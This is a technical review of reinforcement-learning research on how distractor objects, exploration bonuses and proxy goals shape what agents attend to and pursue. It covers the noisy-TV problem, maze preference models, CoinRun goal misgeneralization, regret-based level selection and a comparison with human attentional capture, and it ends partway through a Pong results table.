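Some agents are trained with a bonus equal to their squared prediction error, summed over pixels. If a maze contains a screen with 100 pixels, each switching randomly between 0 and 1, the best prediction for every pixel is 0.5. That prediction is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus stays at $100\times0.5^2=25$ per step. A new corridor may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus disappears once the agent can predict what it sees there. The agent then gets the most reward by standing in front of the screen, even though the screen doesn't help with the task. Researchers call this the noisy-TV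 problem.

One way to avoid this is to train several predictors and reward the agent when their predictions differ. The predictions differ in an unfamiliar corridor. For a screen of random images, all the predictors learn to predict the same average, so the differences shrink even though each predictor keeps making large errors. Until the predictors have trained on enough of the screen's images, their predictions can differ there too, and the agent is still rewarded for watching it.

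Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, refined this idea with a reward they call conditional information gain. It pays less for a step whose disagreement resembles that of earlier steps in the same planned sequence. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t=\log\!\left(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\right)$$

where $K_{tt}$ is the predictors' disagreement at that step and $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of ordinary noise ($d$ here is the number of dimensions in the agent's internal state). The last term removes the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already cover. It uses $\mathbf{k}$, which measures how similar the disagreement at step $t$ is to that at each earlier step, and $\tilde K$, which holds the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise estimate added on its diagonal.

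If two steps each have a disagreement of 1, the noise estimate is 0.1, and their disagreements are unrelated, the second step earns a reward of $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. If the similarity between their disagreements is 0.9, it earns $\log(1.1-0.81/1.1)$, or about −1.0. A step in front of a random screen has a disagreement near zero once the predictors have learned to predict the screen's average, and it earns about $\log 0.1=-2.3$.

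Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six other exploration bonuses on twelve tasks, with five runs per method and task. Agents received no reward for the tasks themselves, so the results depend only on where the bonuses led them. Five tasks included a random distractor that responded to the agent's actions. One of the bonuses, ICM, is designed to disregard changes that the agent can't influence, so it doesn't filter out this distractor.

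The table shows results for three grid-world tasks that included the distractor and required actions such as fetching keys and opening doors.

| Bonus | What it pays for | Successes with the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Prediction errors, leaving out what the agent can't influence | Near zero |
| RND | Observations that are new to a trained predictor | Near zero |
| APT | Visiting a wide variety of states | Near zero |
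| E3B | States that are new within the current episode | Near zero |
| E3B × Plan2Explore | The two bonuses multiplied | Near zero |
| Plan2Explore | Disagreement between predictors | Some on every task |
| Conditional information gain | Disagreement not covered by earlier steps | More than Plan2Explore on every task |

On one maze without the distractor, APT agents had about twice as many successes as agents trained with conditional information gain, but with the distractor APT agents had almost none. The two bonuses that still worked both rely on disagreement, so their resistance to the distractor comes from disagreement and not from the new correction for repetition. The correction improved exploration further, and often did so without a distractor too.

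The two continuous-control tasks with a distractor gave less uniform results. In a maze with a four-legged agent, agents using conditional information gain explored almost as much as they had without the distractor, while those using Plan2Explore explored less. RND, APT and E3B also did badly, but they had done badly without the distractor too, so the distractor can't be the main reason. In a puzzle with nine buttons, the distractor had a smaller effect. RND kept most of its performance, and the combination of E3B and Plan2Explore did better than without the distractor and beat every other method. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

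The study counted successes and measured the range of situations agents reached, but it did not measure attention. The results show that agents with a disagreement bonus were less drawn to the distractor, but these agents might still represent it in detail, since their world model has to predict everything in view.

### A target that changes between games

An object can also gain or lose its reward from one game to the next. If an agent must collect one type of object in the first game and another in the second, its old weights still favour the first type. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020) tested a method for this problem, *Selective Particle Attention*, in a simple object-collection game. The method keeps attention separate from the rest of what the agent has learned. It tries out combinations of visual features and favours those that predict reward accurately, so after a change it can select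 different features without relearning the features themselves. They reported that agents using the method learned faster and coped better with sudden changes than agents that attended to all features or to random subsets. Unlike the agents in Pong, these agents had a built-in mechanism for shifting attention, so the result doesn't show how quickly an ordinary network would stop attending to an old target.

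## How a distractor in training changes which objects an agent later pursues

A distractor in training can change what an agent pursues later. If the only object in a maze is a red cross, an agent can find it by heading for anything red or anything cross-shaped, and both rules earn the same reward. If the maze also contains a red plus sign that carries no reward, heading for anything red often leads to the wrong object. Brown and Young studied such cases with ordinary networks and built a model that predicts which features an agent comes to value. They also changed the goal partway through training to see what happened to the old preference.

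### How the maze agents were trained and tested

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as a colour image and moves one square at a time. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives -0.1. Goals come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), for twelve possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal throughout, and others on one goal and then a second. In some training runs, the maze also contained a visible distractor. All 298 agents learned with PPO and had the same type of network, with 4.8 million weights.

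After training, Brown and Young put two objects in the maze and recorded how often the agent reached each one, or neither. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond), for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. They then gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

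$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If $A$ leads $B$ by 400 points, the agent reaches $A$ ten times as often as $B$. Reaching neither object counts as a third option, with a score of zero.

A single score per object makes sense only if an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds also prefers crosses to diamonds. Brown and Young tested this consistency by calculating each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and using them to predict its preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

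Agents sometimes reach an object without pursuing it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object in a small maze and found that agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the visible goal, so they treated an 80% preference as complete. Such accidents should also make preferences in Brown and Young's mazes look weaker than they are, though the rate may differ there.

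### Shape, colour and luck

Shape usually had more influence than colour on which new objects Brown and Young's agents pursued. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the outcome depended on the particular shape. Crosses had the strongest effect of any shape or colour. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black, so colour is a poor guide to a black goal.

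Earlier maze agents seemed to choose objects by colour rather than shape. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this comparison had put shape at a disadvantage, because the agents saw a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers drew new objects that stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

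The proposed explanation is that the network receives red, green and blue as three separate inputs, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either one. If it uses the red input, it can detect a yellow gem but not a green line. If it uses the green input, it can detect both, and the line also has the right shape. On a black background, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. The reward didn't favor either input, so which one an agent used depended on the random seed.

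Rare preferences also appeared by chance. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any one agent's preferences, including those of the red-diamond agent above, could be partly due to chance. Their averages over many goals are more reliable, and Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. They attribute the advantage of shape to their convolutional network. The earlier mazes gave a different result with another convolutional network and other images, so shape may not have the same advantage elsewhere.

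### What happens when the goal changes

Agents continued to prefer the features of their first goal after training on a second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents trained without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them.

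When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had less need to learn its shape. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of the order of the goals.

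The old goal, a blue diamond, was absent from the second stage, which helps explain why the agent's preference for it persisted. The agent never reached a blue diamond that brought no reward, so nothing directly penalised the preference, and the agent could do well without losing it. These results don't show how an agent would treat an old goal that stayed in view but no longer brought reward.

### A model of how preferences form

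Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the millions of weights in the network with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. Let $\phi$ list an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others. The object's value is

$$v=\phi\cdot S w$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers that change during training. The saliency matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. ("Saliency" here has nothing to do with saliency maps.)

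The model then turns values into choices with a softmax rule. If goal $g$ and distractor $d$ are both in the maze, the probability of reaching the goal is

$$\Pi_g=\frac{e^{v_g}}{e^{v_g}+e^{v_d}+1}$$

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, an option whose value is fixed at zero. Without a distractor, the term $e^{v_d}$ disappears.

Training consists of repeatedly adjusting $w$ in the direction that most increases

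$$J=\Pi_g+\tau\,h(\Pi_g)$$

where $h$ is entropy, which is highest when $\Pi_g$ is one half. The second term keeps the model from becoming certain of reaching the goal, as real agents never quite are. When the goal changes, the model starts the next stage with the $w$ it had at the end of the last one.

The model has 57 fitted parameters, which are the same for every agent: 55 in $S$, the entropy weight $\tau$ and a starting value. Once they are fixed, the model predicts an agent's choices from that agent's training history alone.

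A simplified version shows why old values persist and shared features block new ones. Suppose all values start at zero, every feature is equally easy to learn, and learning about one feature doesn't spill over to others, so $S$ is the identity matrix. Without a distractor, training raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$, or about 1.43 at the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698. Each of the goal's two features gains the same amount.

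| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

In the last row, red already gives the new goal half the value it needs. Red and cross split the remaining half, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Brown and Young point out the similarity to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light later paired with the tone.

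### What the distractor teaches

With a distractor in the maze, the agent also has to choose the right object. Leave out the entropy term for now and keep $S$ as the identity matrix. The gradient of the probability of reaching the goal is then

$$\frac{\partial \Pi_g}{\partial w}=\Pi_g\big[(1-\Pi_g)\,\phi_g-\Pi_d\,\phi_d\big]$$

where $\Pi_d$ is the probability of reaching the distractor. At the start of training, all values are zero, so the goal, the distractor and "neither" each have a probability of 1/3. A feature that only the goal has receives

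$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac29$$

A feature that only the distractor has receives

$$-\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=-\tfrac19$$

A feature that both objects share receives the sum of the two, 1/9. Without a distractor, the agent initially reaches the goal with probability 1/2, and each of the goal's features receives 1/4.

When training includes a red plus sign that brings no reward, the agent can learn that "cross" predicts reward better than "red". "Cross" then gains twice as much value as "red" and "plus" loses value, whereas "cross" and "red" gain equally without the plus sign.

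The gradient for the shared feature, red, can be written as $\Pi_g\Pi_0$, where $\Pi_0$ is the probability of reaching neither object. Valuing red makes the agent more likely to go to one of the two objects, but doesn't help it choose between them. As the agent gets better at reaching objects, $\Pi_0$ falls and training adds less and less to the value of red. The gradient for cross is $\Pi_g(\Pi_0+\Pi_d)$, because valuing cross helps the agent both reach an object and choose the goal over the distractor.

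For a red cross and a red plus, the two-to-one ratio of cross to red lasts throughout training in the simplified model. Putting the entropy term back multiplies all three gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio. At the fitted $\tau$, an agent trained with the distractor ends with values of 1.42 for cross, 0.71 for red and −0.71 for plus, while an agent trained without it ends with 0.72 for both cross and red. In a test with a blue cross and a red ring, neither of which appeared in training, the agent trained without the distractor reaches them equally often, while the agent trained with it reaches the blue cross about twice as often.

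This agent's negative value for plus makes it less likely to approach any object of that shape, so it has not learned to ignore the distractor's shape. In the simplified model, the distractor, a red plus, ends with a value of zero because its colour adds as much value as its shape subtracts. The agent can still go to the distractor at that value, and is as likely to reach it as to reach neither object.

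Some features are easier to learn than others in the real mazes. Brown and Young publish the fitted $S$, which can replace the identity matrix in the same calculation. The table gives the first change in the value of red and of cross when the goal is a red cross, again with all values at zero and no entropy term.

| Distractor | Red, equal saliency | Cross, equal saliency | Red, fitted saliency | Cross, fitted saliency |
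|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 2.12 |
| Red plus | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 2.04 |
| Blue cross | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Without a distractor, cross gains about twice as much as red because crosses are easier for these agents to learn. Adding a red plus as a distractor raises this ratio to about six, but a blue cross makes the agent learn red slightly faster than cross. The model therefore predicts that a well-chosen distractor can cancel these agents' strong tendency to rely on the cross shape, at least early in training.

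The agents in the earlier mazes could not learn from training whether the yellow line's shape or its colour mattered. If the training mazes had also contained a yellow gem without reward, an agent that headed for anything yellow would often have gone to the wrong object. The designer could therefore have taught the agents to rely more on shape without changing the reward for the line.

### How well the model predicts agents trained with distractors

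Brown and Young tested whether the model carries over to agents trained with a distractor by fitting it only to agents trained without one, then using it to predict the choices of agents trained with one. They measured the error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for guessing that the two objects and "neither" were equally likely. Fitting the model to all the agents at once gave about the same error (0.151), though that figure covers a different set of agents.

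The softmax rule and gradient ascent, with parameters learned from single-object mazes, are therefore enough to predict a good deal about training with two objects. Including spill-over between features improves the predictions. Without it, the error on the agents trained with distractors was 0.176. A version that considered only the last stage of training had a higher error, 0.190, so earlier goals matter too. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.158.

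These comparisons don't show how much of the accuracy comes from including the distractor, because every version that Brown and Young tested except equal guessing includes it. Comparing against a version that received the same list of goals but no distractors would show this. That version might predict nearly as well if the goals explain most of the agents' preferences.

A more direct test would compare agents trained on the same goal with and without a distractor. If the derivation is right, a distractor that shares the goal's colour should lower the agent's preference for that colour relative to the goal's shape. Brown and Young's appendix charts the preferences of each agent trained with a distractor, but its average preferences for individual features include only agents trained without one. So it gives no single figure for how far a distractor shifted agents' preferences from a feature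 it shared with the goal to one that only the goal had.

Across all agents, the model captured most of what a simple sum of feature values could. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.125 when Brown and Young fitted such a sum separately to each agent's observed choices, and 0.368 for equal guessing. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the pairs without near-ties. This fell to 79% without the cases in which agents reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach anything.

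The study covers one learning algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Agents trained with DQN might form preferences differently. The model also represents each object as the sum of a colour and a shape, so it may work less well for objects that share both, such as the two balls in Beylier and colleagues' Pong game.

### Old rewards and human attention

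People also respond to objects that used to bring them reward. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 participants search for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report the direction of a line inside it. A correct answer usually earned 5 cents for one colour and 1 cent for the other. After 1,008 trials, the rewards stopped, and participants instead had to find the one shape that differed from the rest, such as a diamond among circles. They knew that colour no longer mattered. The target was never red or green, but on half the trials one of the other shapes was red or green.

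Participants took 665 milliseconds on average when neither colour was present, 673 when the low-reward colour was present and 681 when the high-reward colour was. They made no more errors when either colour was present. A shorter version with 240 training trials and larger rewards gave similar results. When 19 of its 24 participants returned 4 to 21 days later and took the test again without further training, the high-reward colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds.

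Anderson and colleagues also trained ten people who received a flat payment and no reward for individual answers. The old target colours did not reliably slow them. The group was small, but the measurements were precise enough that a 16-millisecond slowing would probably have shown up. This suggests that the effect depends on reward and not just on a habit of looking for red and green.

Later researchers questioned how far reward alone explains the result. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* notes that participants in this design repeatedly select the rewarded colour during training, so they might later look at it because they had selected it so often. A version by Le Pelley and colleagues, described in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*, avoids this problem because the distractor was never the target, though its colour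 showed how much participants could earn on that trial.

In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, Bucker and Theeuwes (2016) had participants work on a task in the middle of the screen while irrelevant coloured shapes appeared. High or low rewards followed the shapes, regardless of what the participants did. Bucker and Theeuwes concluded that value-driven attentional capture comes from Pavlovian learning, in which a person learns that one thing predicts another.

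In a second study, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), Anderson, Laurent and Yantis used distractors that already stood out from the other shapes. A distractor that had once brought a large reward slowed people more than an equally conspicuous one that had brought a small reward, but this difference disappeared over several hundred trials.

### Why similar behaviour may have different causes

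Brown and Young's agents and these participants both responded to features that had earlier brought reward. But the participants kept seeing the old colours without reward throughout the test, whereas the agents trained without distractors never saw their old goal in the second stage. These agents' preferences may therefore have persisted without being hard to unlearn.

The simplified model gives a prediction for the missing case, in which an agent is trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. If no blue diamond appears in the second stage, its value stays at 1.43, and the agent will later reach a blue diamond presented on its own 81% of the time. If the blue diamond stays in the maze as a distractor, its value falls to about 0.03 once the second stage converges, and the agent will reach it only about half the time. A real network might keep more of the old preference, since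 the gradient that removes it shrinks as the agent improves. Researchers would need to measure how the preference changes over training to compare it with the fading that Anderson and colleagues saw in people.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. The people still answered correctly, and the evidence that their attention shifted is a delay of a few hundredths of a second. The maze agents gave no separate response, so Brown and Young could record only which object each agent reached. An agent that attended to an old goal but still went to the new one would count as a success in this test.

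Bucker and Theeuwes's design would allow a sharper test of whether agents show anything like the human effect. Agents would receive rewards that they can't influence, each preceded by a certain colour, and would then be tested with that colour as a distractor. When a reward arrives whatever the agent does, the average policy-gradient update is zero, so an agent that learned only from such updates should develop no tendency to approach the colour. An actor-critic agent such as PPO could still respond to it, because its critic learns that the colour predicts reward and the actor usually shares most of the critic's network. Training some actor-critic agents with separate networks for the actor and the critic would show whether the shared layers cause any such effect.

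### A priority field for artificial agents

An artificial agent can also show an effect of past experience without learning from reward at all. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, based an agent on a theory of human attention in which people look where a "priority map" has its highest values. For each direction $q$ in which the agent could move, they added three terms:

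$$F(q)=f_S(S(q))+f_G(G(q))+f_H(H(q))$$

$S$ is the threat of a collision in that direction, $G$ is how well the direction matches the way to the goal, and $H$ is the influence of recent goal locations. A small network then turns the resulting priority field into a movement.

The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. It learned by imitating 20 demonstrations from a scripted expert. The expert had no memory, so Zhang and Cao turned off the history term during training and later set its strength by hand.

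The next experiment tested whether the agent would anticipate where the goal would appear. For 90 trials, the goal appeared on the left 70% of the time. While waiting for it, the agent with memory drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left, whereas an otherwise identical agent without memory stayed within about 4 pixels of the centre. In the next 90 trials, the goal was equally likely to appear on either side, and the two agents' average drift was no longer distinguishable.

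This doesn't test value-driven capture, because the agent received no reward and its history term stored the locations of past goals, not the colours or shapes of objects. The agent would drift in the same way whether reaching those goals had once earned a large reward, a small one or none. The drift also follows fairly directly from a memory that the researchers built in, so it doesn't show that training would produce such a memory. Zhang and Cao name reward-based learning as a possible extension.

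## How reward-free objects cause failures in new environments

An agent can rely on a reward-free object throughout training without losing reward, then fail when the object moves, changes or disappears. An agent that scores low in the new environment may still be pursuing the right outcome but taking its information from the wrong object. It may instead be skilfully pursuing something the reward was not meant to encourage, or it may have stopped doing anything useful. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and the right test depends on how the object was related to the reward in training.

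### Objects that go with progress

In the game Sonic the Hedgehog, the character runs to the right past enemies and obstacles. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels with a reward for horizontal progress and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method highlighted the timer in the top-left corner and background objects such as clouds, neither of which affects when the character should jump.

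The game's clock and background both correlate with progress. Because the game is deterministic, the same moves bring the character to the same place at the same time, so an agent that has memorised a run can use the clock to tell where it is. The background slides backward as the character advances. Song and colleagues call it observational overfitting when an agent relies on visible features that correlate with progress in the training levels but are no use in new ones.

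They also trained agents that saw only the scoreboard, and these agents still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. The scoreboard therefore holds enough information to earn that reward, although an agent that sees the whole screen might not use it. Training with a black rectangle over the scoreboard gives better evidence that such agents do use it. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger design called IMPALA. These gains of 8% and 11% are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40.

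The scoreboard accounts for only a small part of the failure. Without it, the agents still scored only about a quarter of their training score, though the two figures may not be quite comparable because test runs began from several positions in each level. The clouds were still in view, and the new levels also had unfamiliar layouts.

The scoreboard contributes to the failure because the agents attend to it. Running right is still the correct goal on a new level, but an agent that times its jumps by the clock will jump at the wrong moments there, which looks like a loss of skill. To distinguish reliance on the clock from a loss of skill, researchers could change only the clock on a level the agent knows, much as Atrey and colleagues changed the score in Amidar. An agent that depends on the clock would then fail even though it has the skills to finish the level.

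### Useful and decorative features

Song and colleagues built a simple model of the problem. If $s$ is the true state of the game and $\theta$ identifies the level, the agent sees

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ produces the useful features, such as the character and the monsters, and works the same way in every level. The function $g_\theta$, which differs between levels, produces the decorative features, such as textures and background. The function $h$ combines them into one picture. The rules and the reward are the same in every level, so any gap between an agent's results on training levels and new levels comes from the decorative features.

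In this model, the decoration within a single level depends on the state, so the agent can use it to choose actions just as well as it can use the useful features. But the way the decoration depends on the state changes from level to level.

A small example shows why reward may not favour useful features over decorative ones. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the best action is also $s$. The useful feature always equals $s$, while the decorative one equals $s$ in some levels and $-s$ in others. The agent's action is $a$ times the useful feature plus $b$ times the decorative one. If it trains only on levels where both features equal $s$, it plays them perfectly whenever $a+b=1$. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. In a level where the decorative feature equals $-s$, the two terms cancel and the agent always outputs zero.

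Suppose now that 1% of the training levels have the reversed sign and that training minimises the squared error. The only perfect weights are now $a=1$ and $b=0$, but the sum $a+b$ approaches its correct value 99 times as fast as the difference $a-b$ does. The agent soon reaches about 0.5 on each weight and plays almost perfectly in 99% of levels, but its weights then approach the correct values very slowly.

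Song and colleagues studied a larger linear problem of this kind, with 100 useful numbers and 1,000 decorative ones. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves some gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. In their experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative features. It shrank when they made the network deeper or wider, even though extra linear layers don't let a linear policy represent anything new. How much an agent relies on decorative features therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the levels and the reward.

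### A coin that is always at the end

In the platform game CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

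This is the reverse of the Pong problem, in which agents attended to an unrewarded ball as well as the rewarded one. Here the agents headed for a place with no reward and neglected the rewarded object. During training, running right had also gotten them the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment:

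$$\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the possible reward functions with weights $\eta(R)$. The right side is the path's probability under arbitrary policies $d$ that need not pursue any goal. If reward is low and the left side is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. The researchers calculated both sides in a small grid world, but in the video games they judged from the agents' behaviour.

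An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than this baseline implied. The coin probably influenced them somewhat, though not enough to make them go to it reliably.

Further tests suggested that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. A saliency map of the critic's output could therefore highlight the wall at the end of the level even if the wall had little effect on the agent's movements.

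Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also trained agents with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level. Those agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

Varying the reward's position during training worked less well in a maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner, and they went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The shape of the levels may explain the difference. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level passes near the coin wherever it is, while an agent heading for one corner of a maze may never come close to the cheese.

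### Keys that are no longer scarce

A reward-free object that is useful in training can also become a distractor later. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

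A test maze has twice as many keys as the agent can use. Under Jong and Stone's definition of irrelevance, the spare keys become irrelevant once the agent holds enough to open the remaining chests. In the training mazes, the agent never had more keys than it could use, so training did not teach it to stop collecting them.

Collecting spare keys delays opening the chests, even if the agent eventually opens just as many. Suppose there are ten keys and three chests, and collecting the seven spare keys takes 70 extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this detour roughly halves the value of every chest the agent opens afterward.

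As in CoinRun, the agents kept their skills and could still find keys and open chests, but they acted as if keys were worth collecting for their own sake. Brown and Young tested preferences more directly, with mazes that made agents choose between two objects. Those mazes can't expose this mistake, because it depends on how many keys the agent already has.

### How many revealing levels are enough

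In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often training must separate the true goal from a proxy, a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training levels. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

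Ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and an agent pursuing the proxy earns nothing in them. Pursuing the proxy then lowers its average return by at most 0.01. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it could produce this agent, which would earn nothing in an environment made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

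The proposed remedy trains on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the difference between the best possible return and what the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so training would concentrate on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the optimum for this worst-case objective is within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. They assume that the agent can see the whole level and that the adversary choosing the levels always finds the worst ones.

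The experiments compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomisation draws them from a fixed distribution. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores levels with high regret and reuses them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to stored levels. To calculate regret, PLR and ACCEL need the best possible return for each level. One version of each method estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, and another calculated it exactly with a program that solved the maze.

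| Task | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed with domain randomisation | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in the top-left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked with fewer |
| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at some shares too low for domain randomisation |
| Collect keys and open chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% | ACCEL worked with exact best returns but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated ones |

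ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even one in 100,000. PLR with estimated returns was the least robust overall.

The dish is the closest of these proxies to a distractor object, since it brings no reward but tends to be where the cheese is. Domain randomisation needed fewer distinguishing levels to overcome the dish than the corner. In CoinRun, the share of distinguishing levels needed was no more than 2%. This share varies a good deal between tasks, so a designer can't assume a threshold from one game will hold in another.

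Regret-based training stopped working in Keys and Chests when it relied on estimates of the best return. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return therefore stays low, the estimated regret is small, and the method does not select the levels it should. ACCEL is less restricted in which levels it can select, which seems to have made this worse.

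The methods also did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer, and with none they had nothing to select. ACCEL could still succeed without them if its edits created some. All of these methods need the reward to be correct in the rare levels. If the designer made a mistake in the reward there, training on those levels more often will teach the agent that mistake.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's return on both the real task and the proxy to identify the fault. In the failing cases, agents trained with domain randomisation earned little real reward in distinguishing levels but scored well on the proxy. An agent that had lost its skills would have scored badly on both.

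### A box beside the wrong ball

A nearby object may mislead an agent even when the correct goal is in plain view. To test for this in the three-ball task in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal put the red box beside the ball named as the goal, put it beside another ball, or left it out. An agent that had learned to look for the box would go to the wrong ball in the second arrangement and have no landmark in the third.

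The decision trees outscored the neural networks in every arrangement, including the familiar ones, so moving the box can't fully explain the networks' lower scores. The relevant measure is how much each policy's score fell from its own score with the box in a familiar place.

The analysis of which inputs mattered doesn't settle the question either. It covers the final action of a successful run, in which the box stood beside the correct ball and made the network less likely to pick the ball up. That is odd for an agent that has learned to use the box as a landmark. Recording which ball the agent picks up would be more informative, because an agent that regularly takes the ball beside the box is using the box as a guide, while one that picks up nothing has probably lost the skill.

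In a related experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant object at a random place during training. The networks learned the task without the object, but only some of the five training runs succeeded with a purple box, which shared neither colour nor shape with the red, green and blue balls. A purple ball or a red box, which each shared one of those features, hurt learning more. The trees learned the task every time, with 5 million training steps compared with the networks' 20 million. The object could also block the agent's path, but that doesn't explain why its resemblance to the balls mattered. Because the networks failed to learn the task during training, a change of environment can't explain the failure.

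### An opponent that stands still

Blüml and colleagues tested what happens when a familiar object changes or disappears. They created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games, by overwriting certain values in the games' memory. They focused on variations that should make a game easier or keep it equally difficult, so a lower score would suggest a flaw in what the agent had learned.

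The main Pong variation holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling toward the agent. This doesn't affect a player who watches the ball, but Delfosse and colleagues' agents relied on the opponent's paddle position, which is out of date when they have to return the ball.

The table shows average scores over the middle half of episodes, on Pong's scale from −21 to 21. For people, this average is calculated for each person and then averaged across people. The last column shows the change in each player's lead over random play, which scores about −21 in both versions. M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN.

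| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
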